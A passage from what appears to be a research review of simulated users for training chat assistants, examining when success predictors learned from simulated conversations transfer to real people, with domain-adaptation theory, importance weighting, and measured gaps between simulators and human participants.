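On this test, the assistant trained with the plain role-player is only slightly better than the untrained one. This result is closer to what the participants found than the training judges' scores were. The other two assistants rank in the same order as in the cross-simulator results, so adding real openings and personas seems to help, but no participants used those two assistants.

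The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and also large in role playing and editing. The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on problems with a correct answer depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve them, while success on open-ended work depends on adapting to what the user wants. If so, the choice of simulated user matters most for tasks where success is hardest to measure automatically.

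Making the simulated user larger helped only when it had been fine-tuned on human data. With newer role-players of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of the criteria, compared with 57.7% for the original persona role-player, and these three results did not differ significantly. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and the largest was significantly better than the others. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but not more like a person.

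For the last row of the table, Suh and colleagues trained the assistant without a simulator. They gave it the opening of a recorded conversation, had it write one reply, and rewarded it with the same judges. On WildBench, the resulting assistant beat those trained with role-players and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. With simulated users, the fine-tuned simulator's assistant was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. People never compared the two assistants, so it is unclear whether a developer with enough real conversations to build a good simulator gains much by building one.

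### Other assistants that people tried

*CollabLLM* reports a better result from a prompted simulator. The paper fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, then asked 201 Mechanical Turk workers to write documents with help from anonymous assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new assistant than with assistants trained without this method, and people spent 10.4% less time.

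This is hard to square with the 50.6% win rate, because Suh and colleagues took their role-player's prompt from *CollabLLM* and modelled their user study on its protocol. The rewards differed, though. In *CollabLLM*, the reward for a whole conversation has a part that depends on the goal and a part that doesn't:

R*(t | g) ≈ S(Extract(t), y_g) − min(λ · tokens, 1) + R_LLM(t)

Extract(t) is the finished work taken from conversation t, y_g is a reference solution for goal g, and S measures how well they match. For writing tasks, y_g is a published article and S counts overlapping phrases. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write. R_LLM is a language model's score for how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

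In simulated writing tasks, the assistant matched the reference article only slightly better than the same Llama model prompted to ask questions (36.8 versus 35.0), but its interactivity score was much higher (92 versus 62). Workers also commented that the new assistant asked useful questions and made suggestions, while the ordinary ones went along with whatever the user said. The benefit to people may therefore have come mainly from rewarding interaction, and a role-player doesn't have to be a realistic user to teach an assistant to ask questions. Because *CollabLLM* changed both the reward and the training partner, we can't tell from its study how much each contributed.

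Sun, Zhou and colleagues also found in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) that rewards for interaction matter. They took precisely specified software and research tasks, rewrote the requests to be vague, and gave the precise version to the simulated user. The agent loses 0.1 points for each question whose answer isn't in the precise version and 0.5 for each question that would require extra work from the user. It gains a small bonus if all its questions are easy to answer. Other terms reward finishing the task and respecting the user's preferences, such as not wanting to be asked any questions.

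An agent trained only to finish the task scored 56.8 on a test of finding the functions that need changing in a codebase, about the same as the 56.3 scored by an agent trained on all the rewards. But it kept the user's effort low in only 42% of conversations, while the other agent did so in 76%. It also followed the user's preferences less often than it had before training. Sun and colleagues report that, in a follow-up study of coding tasks, agents trained with simulated users significantly improved real users' satisfaction.

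The reward for easy questions depends on the hidden precise request, just as the restaurant label depended on the hidden goal. So *CollabLLM* and the study by Sun and colleagues both tested what an assistant had learned from goal-based rewards. Neither used people's conversations to test a model that judges success without being given the goal.

### Comparing predicted ratings with people's own

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* comes closest to testing the predictor. Its simulators rate the assistant from 1 to 5 before each new user message, and the paper compares these ratings with ratings from people.

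The simulators learned to copy ratings that came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, not from the users. Gemini read each WildChat conversation, including the user's next message, and inferred what the user thought of the previous reply. It usually had little evidence. By its count, users criticized the assistant in 14% of turns, praised it in 1%, and carried on without doing either in the remaining 85%.

The paper used human ratings from SimulatorArena, a set of 909 conversations in which people worked with assistants on mathematics problems or documents and then rated the assistant. The simulator read each conversation and gave a rating after every reply. The paper averaged these ratings for each conversation and calculated their Spearman correlation with the people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.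 For comparison, the paper prompted ordinary Gemma 3 models of the same sizes to act as users and give ratings.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Prompted model | Simulator trained to rate | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.067 to 0.214 |
| 12 | 0.295 | 0.401 | 0.039 to 0.174 |
| 27 | 0.343 | 0.383 | −0.019 to 0.100 |

Training helped the two smaller models, but the gain for the largest could be due to chance. Simulators built on Qwen2.5, another model family, gave similar correlations of 0.39 to 0.40. Most of the improvement in the Gemma simulators came from the document conversations. None of the gains on mathematics was significant, and the largest simulator scored slightly below the prompted model.

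A correlation of 0.40 is far from reliable. If both sets of ratings were normally distributed and we picked two conversations at random, the simulator would give the higher rating to the one people also rated higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.24, the figure would be about 58%. Even a perfect judge of success would fall short of a correlation of 1, because human ratings are noisy and people differ in how generous they are. The paper doesn't estimate how far short.

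Larger simulators also got better at matching Gemini without getting better at matching people. Their correlation with Gemini's inferred ratings for held-out WildChat conversations rose with size from 0.39 to 0.43 to 0.45, while their correlation with people's ratings in SimulatorArena stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. The two sets contain different kinds of conversation, which may explain some of this gap. The gap would also be consistent with larger simulators learning Gemini's rating habits more closely.

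The simulators in this test learned from real conversations with inferred ratings, whereas the Cambridge proposal's restaurant predictor learned from simulated conversations with computed labels. The correlations are therefore some evidence of how well a model can judge people's conversations without a stated goal, but much weaker evidence of whether labels computed in simulation transfer.

The paper then used the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. On WildBench, the share of criteria the assistant satisfied rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. When a separate 14-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward instead, with the same simulator, the assistant reached 41.1%. The simulator's own ratings therefore worked about as well and took less than half the computation.

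The prompted simulator of the same size gave ratings that agreed much less well with people's, at 0.24 against 0.38, yet an assistant trained on them still reached 40.5%. Repeated runs of one trained assistant varied by up to a percentage point, so the difference between the two assistants' scores is hardly worth interpreting. A small assistant that starts at 29% may have so much room to improve that a crude reward is enough. A language model did all the scoring, so the paper doesn't show whether people would prefer any of these assistants.

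### Unseen simulators as a stand-in for people

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built *MIMESIS*, a 9-billion-parameter simulated user, from human conversations and used it to train agents. They tested the agents on nine simulated users that no agent had met in training. Agents trained against *MIMESIS* averaged 29.5 across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents trained against GPT-5.5 playing the user. The *MIMESIS* agents did better with all nine users. They then added a coaching step, in which a model reads the simulated user's private thoughts after each reply and writes a note on how the agent could have done better. This raised the average to 31.1.

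Suh and colleagues suggest that tests across simulators can be a practical proxy for tests with people. In their study, both kinds of test favored the same trained assistant, but they gave conflicting results on whether training with the plain role-player had helped at all. A gain of three to five points across unseen simulators is therefore a reason to run a trial with people, but it isn't enough to predict how that trial would turn out.

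*MIMESIS* includes one direct comparison with people, on τ-bench. Phan and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82.4 to 84.4% of those with three leading commercial models, so a developer relying on those models would have overestimated the agent's success rate with people by about 20 percentage points. With small general-purpose models as customers, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. With simulators trained specifically to imitate users, it was always within about 10 points of the rate with people.

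Phan and colleagues also sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success with simulated users to success with people. The average gap was 0.07 when *MIMESIS* simulated the users and 0.19 when GPT-5.5 did. Success was computed on tasks with recorded goals, so these gaps measure how well each simulator reproduces the difficulty of serving people, not how well a model can judge success from the transcript.

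### Whose goals were they?

The people in these trials mostly worked on goals that researchers had given them. Su and colleagues wanted to learn from real users but say they had no service to attract any, so their callers followed instruction sheets. The workers in *CollabLLM* wrote documents because the study asked them to. Suh and colleagues tried to approximate users who really have an intent by letting people choose one from a list, so that they could write about something familiar. The researchers avoided fully open requests because people might paste in private material, such as personal emails.

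Assigning testers a goal removes much of the difficulty that the predictor is supposed to handle. Their instruction sheet lists every requirement, and they can read these out one by one, much as the agenda-based simulated user does. Testers have no wishes beyond the sheet unless they invent them, so they are very unlikely to behave like the caller who wants Indian food and never mentions it. They also don't have to eat at the restaurant or send the personal statement to anyone, so they may never discover a failure that would matter to a real user.

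WildBench comes closer to testing users with their own goals, because its requests come from people who wanted something from a chatbot. But those people never saw the new replies, which language models graded using a checklist. None of these studies let people bring their own goals, trained an assistant on predicted success, and then asked the same people whether they had achieved those goals.

There is some evidence that such users would be harder to judge. Phan and colleagues designed their simulator's behaviour using ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. They had GPT-5.6 label behaviour that makes a user difficult to serve, starting from a list of 16 categories, and then merge its labels into 13 kinds. The most common, with 285 instances, was judging an answer by a standard the user had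 never stated. The next most common, with 94, was adding requirements after the assistant had made progress. A predictor given only the transcripts, without the users' private reports, would have had no evidence of many of those unstated standards.

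## Under what conditions is the transferred prediction correct?

A transferred success predictor is correct about callers in general when its output matches the share of people with the same transcript who got what they wanted. This is possible even if the transcript doesn't reveal what a particular caller wanted. For example, if 85 of every 100 people who have a certain conversation get what they wanted, the correct probability for that conversation is 0.85, although we can't tell from it whether any one of them succeeded.

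Su and colleagues argued informally that their predictor would transfer. The derivation below gives the exact conditions for this. It doesn't come from a published source, but it uses only Bayes' rule and the definition of success. The later theorems on domain adaptation and importance weighting are published results, but most of the numbers put into them are new calculations.

### What the predictor learns from simulated users

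Let S stand for the simulated users and R for the real people who replace them. The goal posterior is the probability of each possible goal given the transcript: P_S(g | x) for simulated users and P_R(g | x) for people. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training on computed labels produces

f_S(x) = Σ_g P_S(g | x) · s(g, x)

This is the share of simulated conversations with transcript x that succeeded. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels leads to this value because, as Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out, the slope of the expected loss is the predicted probability minus the true one. The loss is therefore lowest where the two are equal. The correct value for people is

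f_R(x) = Σ_g P_R(g | x) · s(g, x)

For a given transcript, s picks out the set of goals that the conversation met. So f_S and f_R are the probabilities that the two posteriors assign to that set. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set, which gives

|f_S(x) − f_R(x)| ≤ TV(x) = ½ Σ_g |P_S(g | x) − P_R(g | x)|

The error reaches this limit only when the conversation met every goal that is more common among simulated users and none that is more common among real users, or the reverse.

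If people define success differently from the program that computed the labels, the bound becomes TV(x) + D(x), where D(x) is the share of people with transcript x whose conversation the two definitions would label differently. For example, τ-bench counts a return as a success even if the agent issued it without asking for confirmation, but a customer might call that a failure.

Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish a behavioural gap, where simulated users act differently from people, from an evaluative gap, where automatic scores differ from people's experience. Their behavioural gap is broader than TV(x) because it includes politeness and verbosity, which may not affect the posterior.

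### The caller who never mentions the food

Suppose 1,300 people call wanting a cheap restaurant in the north and its phone number. Of these, 700 want nothing else. The other 600 also want a particular type of food, but 300 of them never mention it. The 700 and these 300 have the same conversation, in which the assistant names a cheap restaurant in the north and gives its number. The restaurant happens to serve the food that 150 of the 300 want. The conversation therefore meets the goals of 850 of the 1,000 people who have it, so f_R(x) = 0.85.

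Simulated callers with the same goals state every constraint. Only those with no food preference produce this transcript, and all of them succeed, so f_S(x) = 1. The predictor's error is 0.15. The probability that the caller has no food preference is 1 under the simulated posterior and 0.70 under the posterior for people, so the total variation distance, which bounds the error, is 0.30. This bound is twice the actual error because the restaurant suited half of the people who had a food preference but did not state it.

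By Su and colleagues' preferred standard, 1 is the right answer, but it is wrong as a probability that callers got what they wanted.

An error of this size can reverse a choice between policies. Under the Cambridge reward, the predictor implies that a three-turn conversation without a question about food has a return of 20 − 3 = 17, but the correct average is 20 × 0.85 − 3 = 14. If asking about food takes one more turn and lets the assistant satisfy everyone, asking earns 20 − 4 = 16. The assistant should therefore ask, but the predicted return is higher for not asking. An error of 0.15 on every transcript would not change the best policy, because it would shift the reward of every conversation by the same amount.

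Under Su and colleagues' 0.5 threshold, probabilities of 0.85 and 1 would receive the same reward even if the predictor were perfect. Awarding 20 times the probability would preserve the difference.

### Changing the assistant

Bayes' rule gives the goal posterior as

P(g | x) ∝ P(g) · Π_t P(u_t | g, h_t) · π(a_t | h_t, u_t)

Here P(g) is the prior, or how common goal g is among users. The user's turn is u_t, the assistant's reply is a_t, and h_t is everything before them. The policy π doesn't depend on g because the assistant never sees the goal. π therefore multiplies every goal's probability by the same number, which cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to one. The posterior depends only on how common each goal is and how users with each goal talk.

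A new policy changes how often each transcript occurs, but not the chance of success among users with a given transcript. This is covariate shift, so Su and colleagues could reasonably pool conversations from policies at different stages of training, and one predictor can in principle score an assistant as it improves. Once the assistant is optimised against the predictor, the predictor's accuracy depends on how it behaves on transcripts that were rare in its training data.

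The cancellation requires users' habits to stay fixed. If callers learn that the assistant handles only simple requests and stop mentioning food, their silence about food no longer provides the same evidence about their goals. The transcript must also contain all the goal-related information that influenced the assistant. If the assistant can see a caller's past orders and the predictor can't, the assistant's choices carry information about the goal that the formula leaves out.

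The predictor also needs the whole transcript, but the Cambridge network received a numerical summary. Suppose the summary doesn't record whether the restaurant was really in the north. Among conversations with the same summary, an early policy might have named a suitable restaurant 60% of the time and a later one 95% of the time. A predictor trained on the early policy would still output 0.60 for the later one. Changing the assistant can therefore change the chance of success given the summary, so the change isn't always pure covariate shift.

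### Changing the user

Replacing simulated users with people changes the prior and the turn probabilities, the parts of the formula that don't cancel. Suh and colleagues treat the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what happens after each reply. On this view, a new kind of user produces different transcripts. The same transcript can also come from different goals. Both problems affect a predictor whose only input is the transcript.

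Some differences between users are harmless. Suppose that for every turn,

P_R(u_t | g, h_t) = c(u_t, h_t) · P_S(u_t | g, h_t)

so that people are more or less likely than simulated users to say a certain thing, by a factor c that is the same for every goal. Then c cancels just as the policy did. For example, simulated users might say "cheap place up north" 2% of the time if they have no food preference and 1% if they have one, while people say it 20% and 10% of the time. People use the phrase ten times as often, but in both groups it is twice as likely from someone with no preference. If the priors also match, the posterior is the same.

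A user's writing style matters to the prediction when it carries information about the user's goal. If real users write short messages because they leave out requirements, a short message should lower the predicted chance of success. A predictor can't learn this from simulated users who include every requirement in a short message.

### Four conditions for a correct prediction

Together, these conditions are enough:

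- Goal posteriors match on the transcripts that people produce. This holds automatically if the transcript reveals the goal, whatever the priors. Strictly, the two posteriors only have to assign the same total probability to the goals that the conversation met.
- People and the labelling program use the same success function.
- The simulated data has coverage, meaning that every kind of transcript met with real users also occurred there. Without it, f_S has no value for some transcripts, and the network's output is an extrapolation.
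- The trained network is close to f_S, including on transcripts that are common among people but rare in simulation.

High accuracy on held-out simulated conversations is evidence only for the last condition, and only for transcripts that are common in simulation. A developer can check coverage with unlabelled recordings of real users. To check the first two conditions, the developer must also know something about what those users wanted.

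An experiment in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much missing coverage can reduce performance. The paper uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer reward functions from behaviour in a simulated recommender system. It then makes each task's preferred genre scarcer, so that good policies have to visit situations that were rare in the source data. With two of the methods, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of behaviour outside the source data. A low-rank method showed no significant decline, so a learner with suitable assumptions can sometimes extrapolate successfully.

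### What domain adaptation theory adds

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on data from one source and used on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a classifier h on the target data, T, using its error on the source data, S:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

For a success predictor, the source is simulated conversations and the target is conversations with people, so f_T is f_R. The first term, ε_S(h), is the error on simulated conversations. The second, d₁, is twice the total variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts. The third is the average difference between the correct answers in the two settings, using whichever distribution gives the smaller average. For any one transcript x, the goal-posterior bound limits this difference to TV(x)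 + D(x). Ben-David and colleagues expect the third term to be small in practice, but it may not be when goals are hidden. It would be 0.15 if every conversation were like the one in the restaurant example.

The second term can make the bound useless. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a classifier separated a default simulator's search messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.88, so it correctly ranked a random pair, one of each kind, 88% of the time. This requires a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2 × 0.12), or 0.51, which makes d₁ at least 1.02. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible error rate. Transfer could still be perfect, however, if the classifier relied on a harmless difference in style.

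Ben-David and colleagues' second theorem uses a narrower distance, which compares the two groups only on sets of transcripts where two rules available to the learner would disagree. The theorem also adds a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single available rule achieves on the two groups. If none of the available rules uses message length, a difference in length alone doesn't increase the distance. A large neural network can represent rules that do use length, so the distance may remain large. A developer can estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell the groups apart from unlabelled conversations, but can't estimate λ without correct labels for real users, which are missing.

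Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether a better algorithm could do without some of these assumptions. Their learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, like a developer with labelled simulated conversations and unlabelled real ones. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, similar distributions of inputs, and a single rule with low error on both groups. The last two together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. With either of those insufficient pairs, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there are cases where the learner has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the target examples.

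One of their examples uses closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and are labeled 0, and the even-numbered points form the target and are labeled 1. No point belongs to both groups, so no point has conflicting labels and covariate shift holds. The two groups also have almost identical positions. A learner that fits a simple cutoff to the source will predict 0 nearly everywhere and get nearly every target point wrong.

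Long free-text conversations almost never repeat word for word, so assuming that identical transcripts have the same chance of success helps little unless similar transcripts also have similar chances. Even if the simulation covers every transcript in the weak sense of giving each some tiny probability, a finite training set may contain none of the transcripts that matter.

Unlabelled recordings are still useful. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions. In some settings, though, most of it can be unlabelled target data, which a deployed assistant collects.

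Another common approach is to train a network to use only features that look alike in simulated and real users. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows by counterexample that such features, together with low source error, don't guarantee low target error. The callers with the unstated food preference are a simple case, because their transcript is already identical to the simulated one.

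### Importance weighting

When the difference really is covariate shift, the standard correction is importance weighting. It gives each simulated conversation the weight

w(x) = P_R(x) / P_S(x)

A transcript that is three times as common among people as in simulation gets a weight of three in training. The average weighted loss on simulated conversations equals the average loss on conversations with people if the weights are exact, coverage holds, and the chance of success given the transcript is the same for simulated users and people.

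The weights average 1 across simulated conversations, but a few may be very large, which makes the weighted data less informative. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure this loss by the effective sample size. As a fraction of the number of examples, it is 1 divided by the average of the squared weights. If that fraction is one half, 10,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 5,000 examples from the target distribution.

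A conversation's weight is a product of one ratio per user turn. Suppose simulated users write a short message half the time, while people do so about 85% of the time. The weight for a short message is then about 1.7 and for a long one about 0.3, and the squared weight averages 1.5. If the turns are independent, the average squared weight over n turns is 1.5ⁿ:

| User turns | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 simulated conversations |
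|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 1,317 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 173 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3 |

These figures assume the exact weights are known and the same assistant took part in both sets of conversations. If the assistant has changed too, each of its turns contributes another ratio. Reinforcement learning researchers face the same problem when they use conversations or games played under one policy to evaluate another. According to *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022), the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation or game. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that two popular refinements aren't guaranteed to reduce the variance when the number of steps is finite.

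In the table, the whole loss could come from message length, which may have nothing to do with success. Jiao and colleagues avoid this loss by first learning a smaller representation of the input, then computing weights on that. The representation must be sufficient, meaning that once we know it, the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction. If message length is irrelevant, differences in it then no longer affect the weights. Other conditions being equal, reducing p inputs to d improves their error bound from roughly n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is the amount of data and β measures smoothness. For β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with 5 inputs. With 74 inputs, the length of the shorter Cambridge turn summary, it takes about 550 billion times as much.

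Jiao and colleagues' method had the highest average accuracy of four variants in experiments on six synthetic and real datasets. They also note that a learned representation can lose predictive information, in which case the chance of success given that representation may differ between the two groups. The summary that omitted the restaurant's location had the same problem.

Even perfect weights wouldn't fix the food example. Every simulated conversation with that transcript succeeded, so giving those conversations more weight still teaches the network to output 1. Ben-David and colleagues, in the impossibility paper, construct two tasks with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data. Reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. The tasks differ only in their target labels, so a developer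 without labels from people can't tell which task they face.

### Recent theory of transferred rewards

Work published in 2026 extends these results from prediction to training on a learned reward. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study language models trained on a reward model that learned from human preferences. They bound the gap between the average reward the model assigns to a policy and the average true reward:

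gap ≤ √(average squared weight) × root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution

An average squared weight of 57.7 gives a multiplier of 7.6. If a predictor mislabels one in sixteen simulated conversations, its root-mean-square error is 0.25 and the bound is 1.9, which is again too large to rule anything out, though the actual gap could still be small. Tang and colleagues also show that the multiplier is at most a factor for the change in prompts times a factor for the change in policy, so the two kinds of shift can compound.

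Their theory assumes a single true reward for each prompt-response pair. In the food example, the true average reward for the same transcript differs between simulated users and people, and this difference must be added to the bound.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards inferred from experts in one environment and used to train a policy in another. The environments may respond differently to the same action, much as real and simulated users do, but they share a reward function that depends on the current state and action. Behaviour in the source environment is consistent with more than one reward function, so a researcher has to fix a normalisation before transferring the reward.

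Hao and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. One learns the reward first and then keeps it fixed, as the Cambridge group did with its predictor. The other solves for the source and target together, which removes the first-order effect of one kind of source error. Both need the source data to cover the relevant situations, and the joint method also needs it to cover situations the target policy reaches. For conversations, the shared-reward assumption is reasonable if the state includes the user's goal. If the state is only the transcript, the assumption amounts to assuming that f_S equals f_R, so it can't be used to show that they are equal.

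### The same problem in economics

Economists face a version of this problem when they want to estimate a policy's long-term effect before they can observe it. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use older data to learn to predict the long-term outcome from short-term ones, then apply the prediction to a new trial.

| Surrogate index | Success predictor |
|---|---|
| Treatment, such as job training | Assistant's policy |
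| Short-term outcomes | Transcript |
| Long-term outcome | Task success |
| Older data with known outcomes | Simulated conversations with computed labels |
| New trial without long-term outcomes | Conversations with people |

The method assumes surrogacy and comparability, as well as a fair comparison between treated and untreated people. Surrogacy requires the long-term outcome to be independent of the treatment, given the short-term outcomes and people's background. Comparability requires the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes to be the same in both datasets. Surrogacy corresponds to the policy cancelling out of the goal posterior, and comparability corresponds to f_S and f_R being equal.

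Economists often question surrogacy because, for example, smaller classes might raise earnings through skills that test scores don't measure. When a success predictor is given the full transcript, surrogacy holds because the assistant doesn't know the user's goal, and the doubtful assumption is comparability. Athey and colleagues note that researchers rarely state comparability formally.

"The Surrogate Index" tests its method on nine years of employment records from a Californian job-training programme in four locations. It treats Riverside as the new trial, hiding its long-term outcomes and learning the prediction from the other three locations. Six quarters of data were enough to predict a long-term effect close to the measured one. The hidden outcomes also made it possible to check both of the method's assumptions. Checking a success predictor the same way requires people whose goals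 are recorded but hidden from the predictor, so that its probabilities can be compared with whether those people got what they wanted.

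## How do simulated users differ from people?

Researchers usually study these differences by giving people and language models the same tasks and assistant, then comparing the conversations. A difference matters for a success predictor if it breaks one of the conditions for transfer. Simulated users may express the same goals differently from people, have different goals, count different outcomes as success, or never produce some of the conversations people have.

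Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench with people in March 2026. They recruited 451 participants in the United States, who read a customer's instructions, chatted with an assistant built on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. They collected three conversations per task, 495 in all. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same assistant.

The assistant passed τ-bench's automatic check in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. The pass rate was higher than with people when most general-purpose models played the customer, but lower with all four models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour. Phan and colleagues appear to have reused the conversations with people, because their figures for people match. Their simulated customers talked to GPT-5.5, so part of the larger gap they found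 may come from a better assistant.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarize how closely a simulator resembles people in an index from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

- D1 covers communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- D2 covers how much information users give and how early they give it.
- D3 covers uncertainty and requests for clarification.
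- D4 covers reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- Eval measures how closely the simulated user's survey answers match people's.
- ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty.

D1 to D4 are each the average of several feature scores. If a feature has the value m for the simulator and h for people, its score is 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h). The table applies this formula to some of the rates that Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

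| Share of customer's turns | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contains a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared different batches of them with each other. DeepSeek was weakest on communication style, scoring 45.1 compared with 87.4 for people.

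Newer simulators have narrowed the gap by about a quarter on an index that Phan and colleagues report without the survey part. People score 91.8 on this index, and DeepSeek-V3.1 would score 76.4. Phan and colleagues' own simulator reached 80.2, and OSim-8B, from *OdysSim* (2026), reached 80.4.

The index compares averages, so a simulator could score perfectly on short turns by using the right number of them in the wrong places. None of the features connects what users say with what they want, so a high index isn't evidence that the goal posteriors match. The index can also be low when the assistant's success rates are realistic. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, the assistant's success rates were as close to its rates with people as the rates for two batches of people were to each other (an ECE of 0.081 in both cases). But Claude's index was only 60.3, because it didn't talk like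 the participants.

Zhou and colleagues retested five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and the simulators ranked in nearly the same order as before. The researchers didn't repeat the conversations with people. The human participants were playing a role, and 89% of them spoke English as their main language.

### How people express their goals

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the request for identification in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later asked for the refund to go through PayPal. It finished in three turns. The person playing the same customer typed just a name and postcode, gave further details only when asked, and took eight turns.

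On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two turns, compared with 32% for people. Conversation length may explain some of this difference, since shorter conversations have fewer later turns.

The predictor reads the finished transcript, so it can still use information that a user gives late. If the assistant never asks, however, that information may never appear. Suppose the assistant refunds the original card without checking. A simulated customer who wanted PayPal would already have said so, but a person may have been waiting to be asked. The same transcript therefore gives different goal posteriors for simulated customers and people, as with the caller who never mentions food. The index doesn't measure how often people end a conversation without mentioning a requirement, although the written instructions would make it possible to count these cases.

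Politeness is less of a concern because it affects the posterior over the user's goals only if it correlates with particular goals or with leaving things out.

### Differences between groups of people

A simulator can also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were simulated success rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, measured by running each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. People from four countries then did four tasks each with the same assistant. They were grouped by country, dialect and age, and most groups had about 40 people.

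The calibration error is ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|, where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The table gives the error in percentage points.

| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
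| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the assistant succeeded in 52.1% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 people. The participants in the first dialect group were all white and those in the second were all Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between them. The differences between countries were not significant.

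Some calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A group of 40 people produces about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so chance alone would give an error of about 5 points. The way the tasks were chosen adds more error. The assistant probably failed some tasks in all five simulated runs through bad luck, so rerunning the simulation would also have produced part of its 30.8% success rate with Americans on those tasks. Neither effect explains the dialect gap in success, because both groups did tasks from the same set.

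The predictor gives similar transcripts the same probability of success, so it goes wrong when their chances of success differ between groups. It can still be accurate for a group with a lower success rate if the failures are visible in the transcripts. Seshadri and colleagues found a kind of failure that could mislead the predictor, in which the assistant took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong replacement item. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English, and 32.2% with simulated users. The researchers didn't test whether the transcripts reveal these errors.

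### Conversations that go badly

The restaurant system provides the clearest example of simulated dialogues failing to cover real ones. Its simulated failures mostly ran to the 30-turn limit, but in a test set of 650 calls from paid testers, Su and colleagues found failures at every length, while the successful calls averaged fewer than ten turns. The simulated user could lose patience only after the assistant had repeated itself a set number of times, whereas people also gave up for other reasons, such as getting inconsistent answers. The training data therefore contained almost no transcripts like that of a caller who hung up after five turns.

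Language models also tend to stay cooperative when something goes wrong. In one of Zhou and colleagues' airline tasks, the assistant found the wrong booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice and bluntly refused to confirm the changes. The GPT-4o customer apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the assistant to add three bags to the booking it had found.

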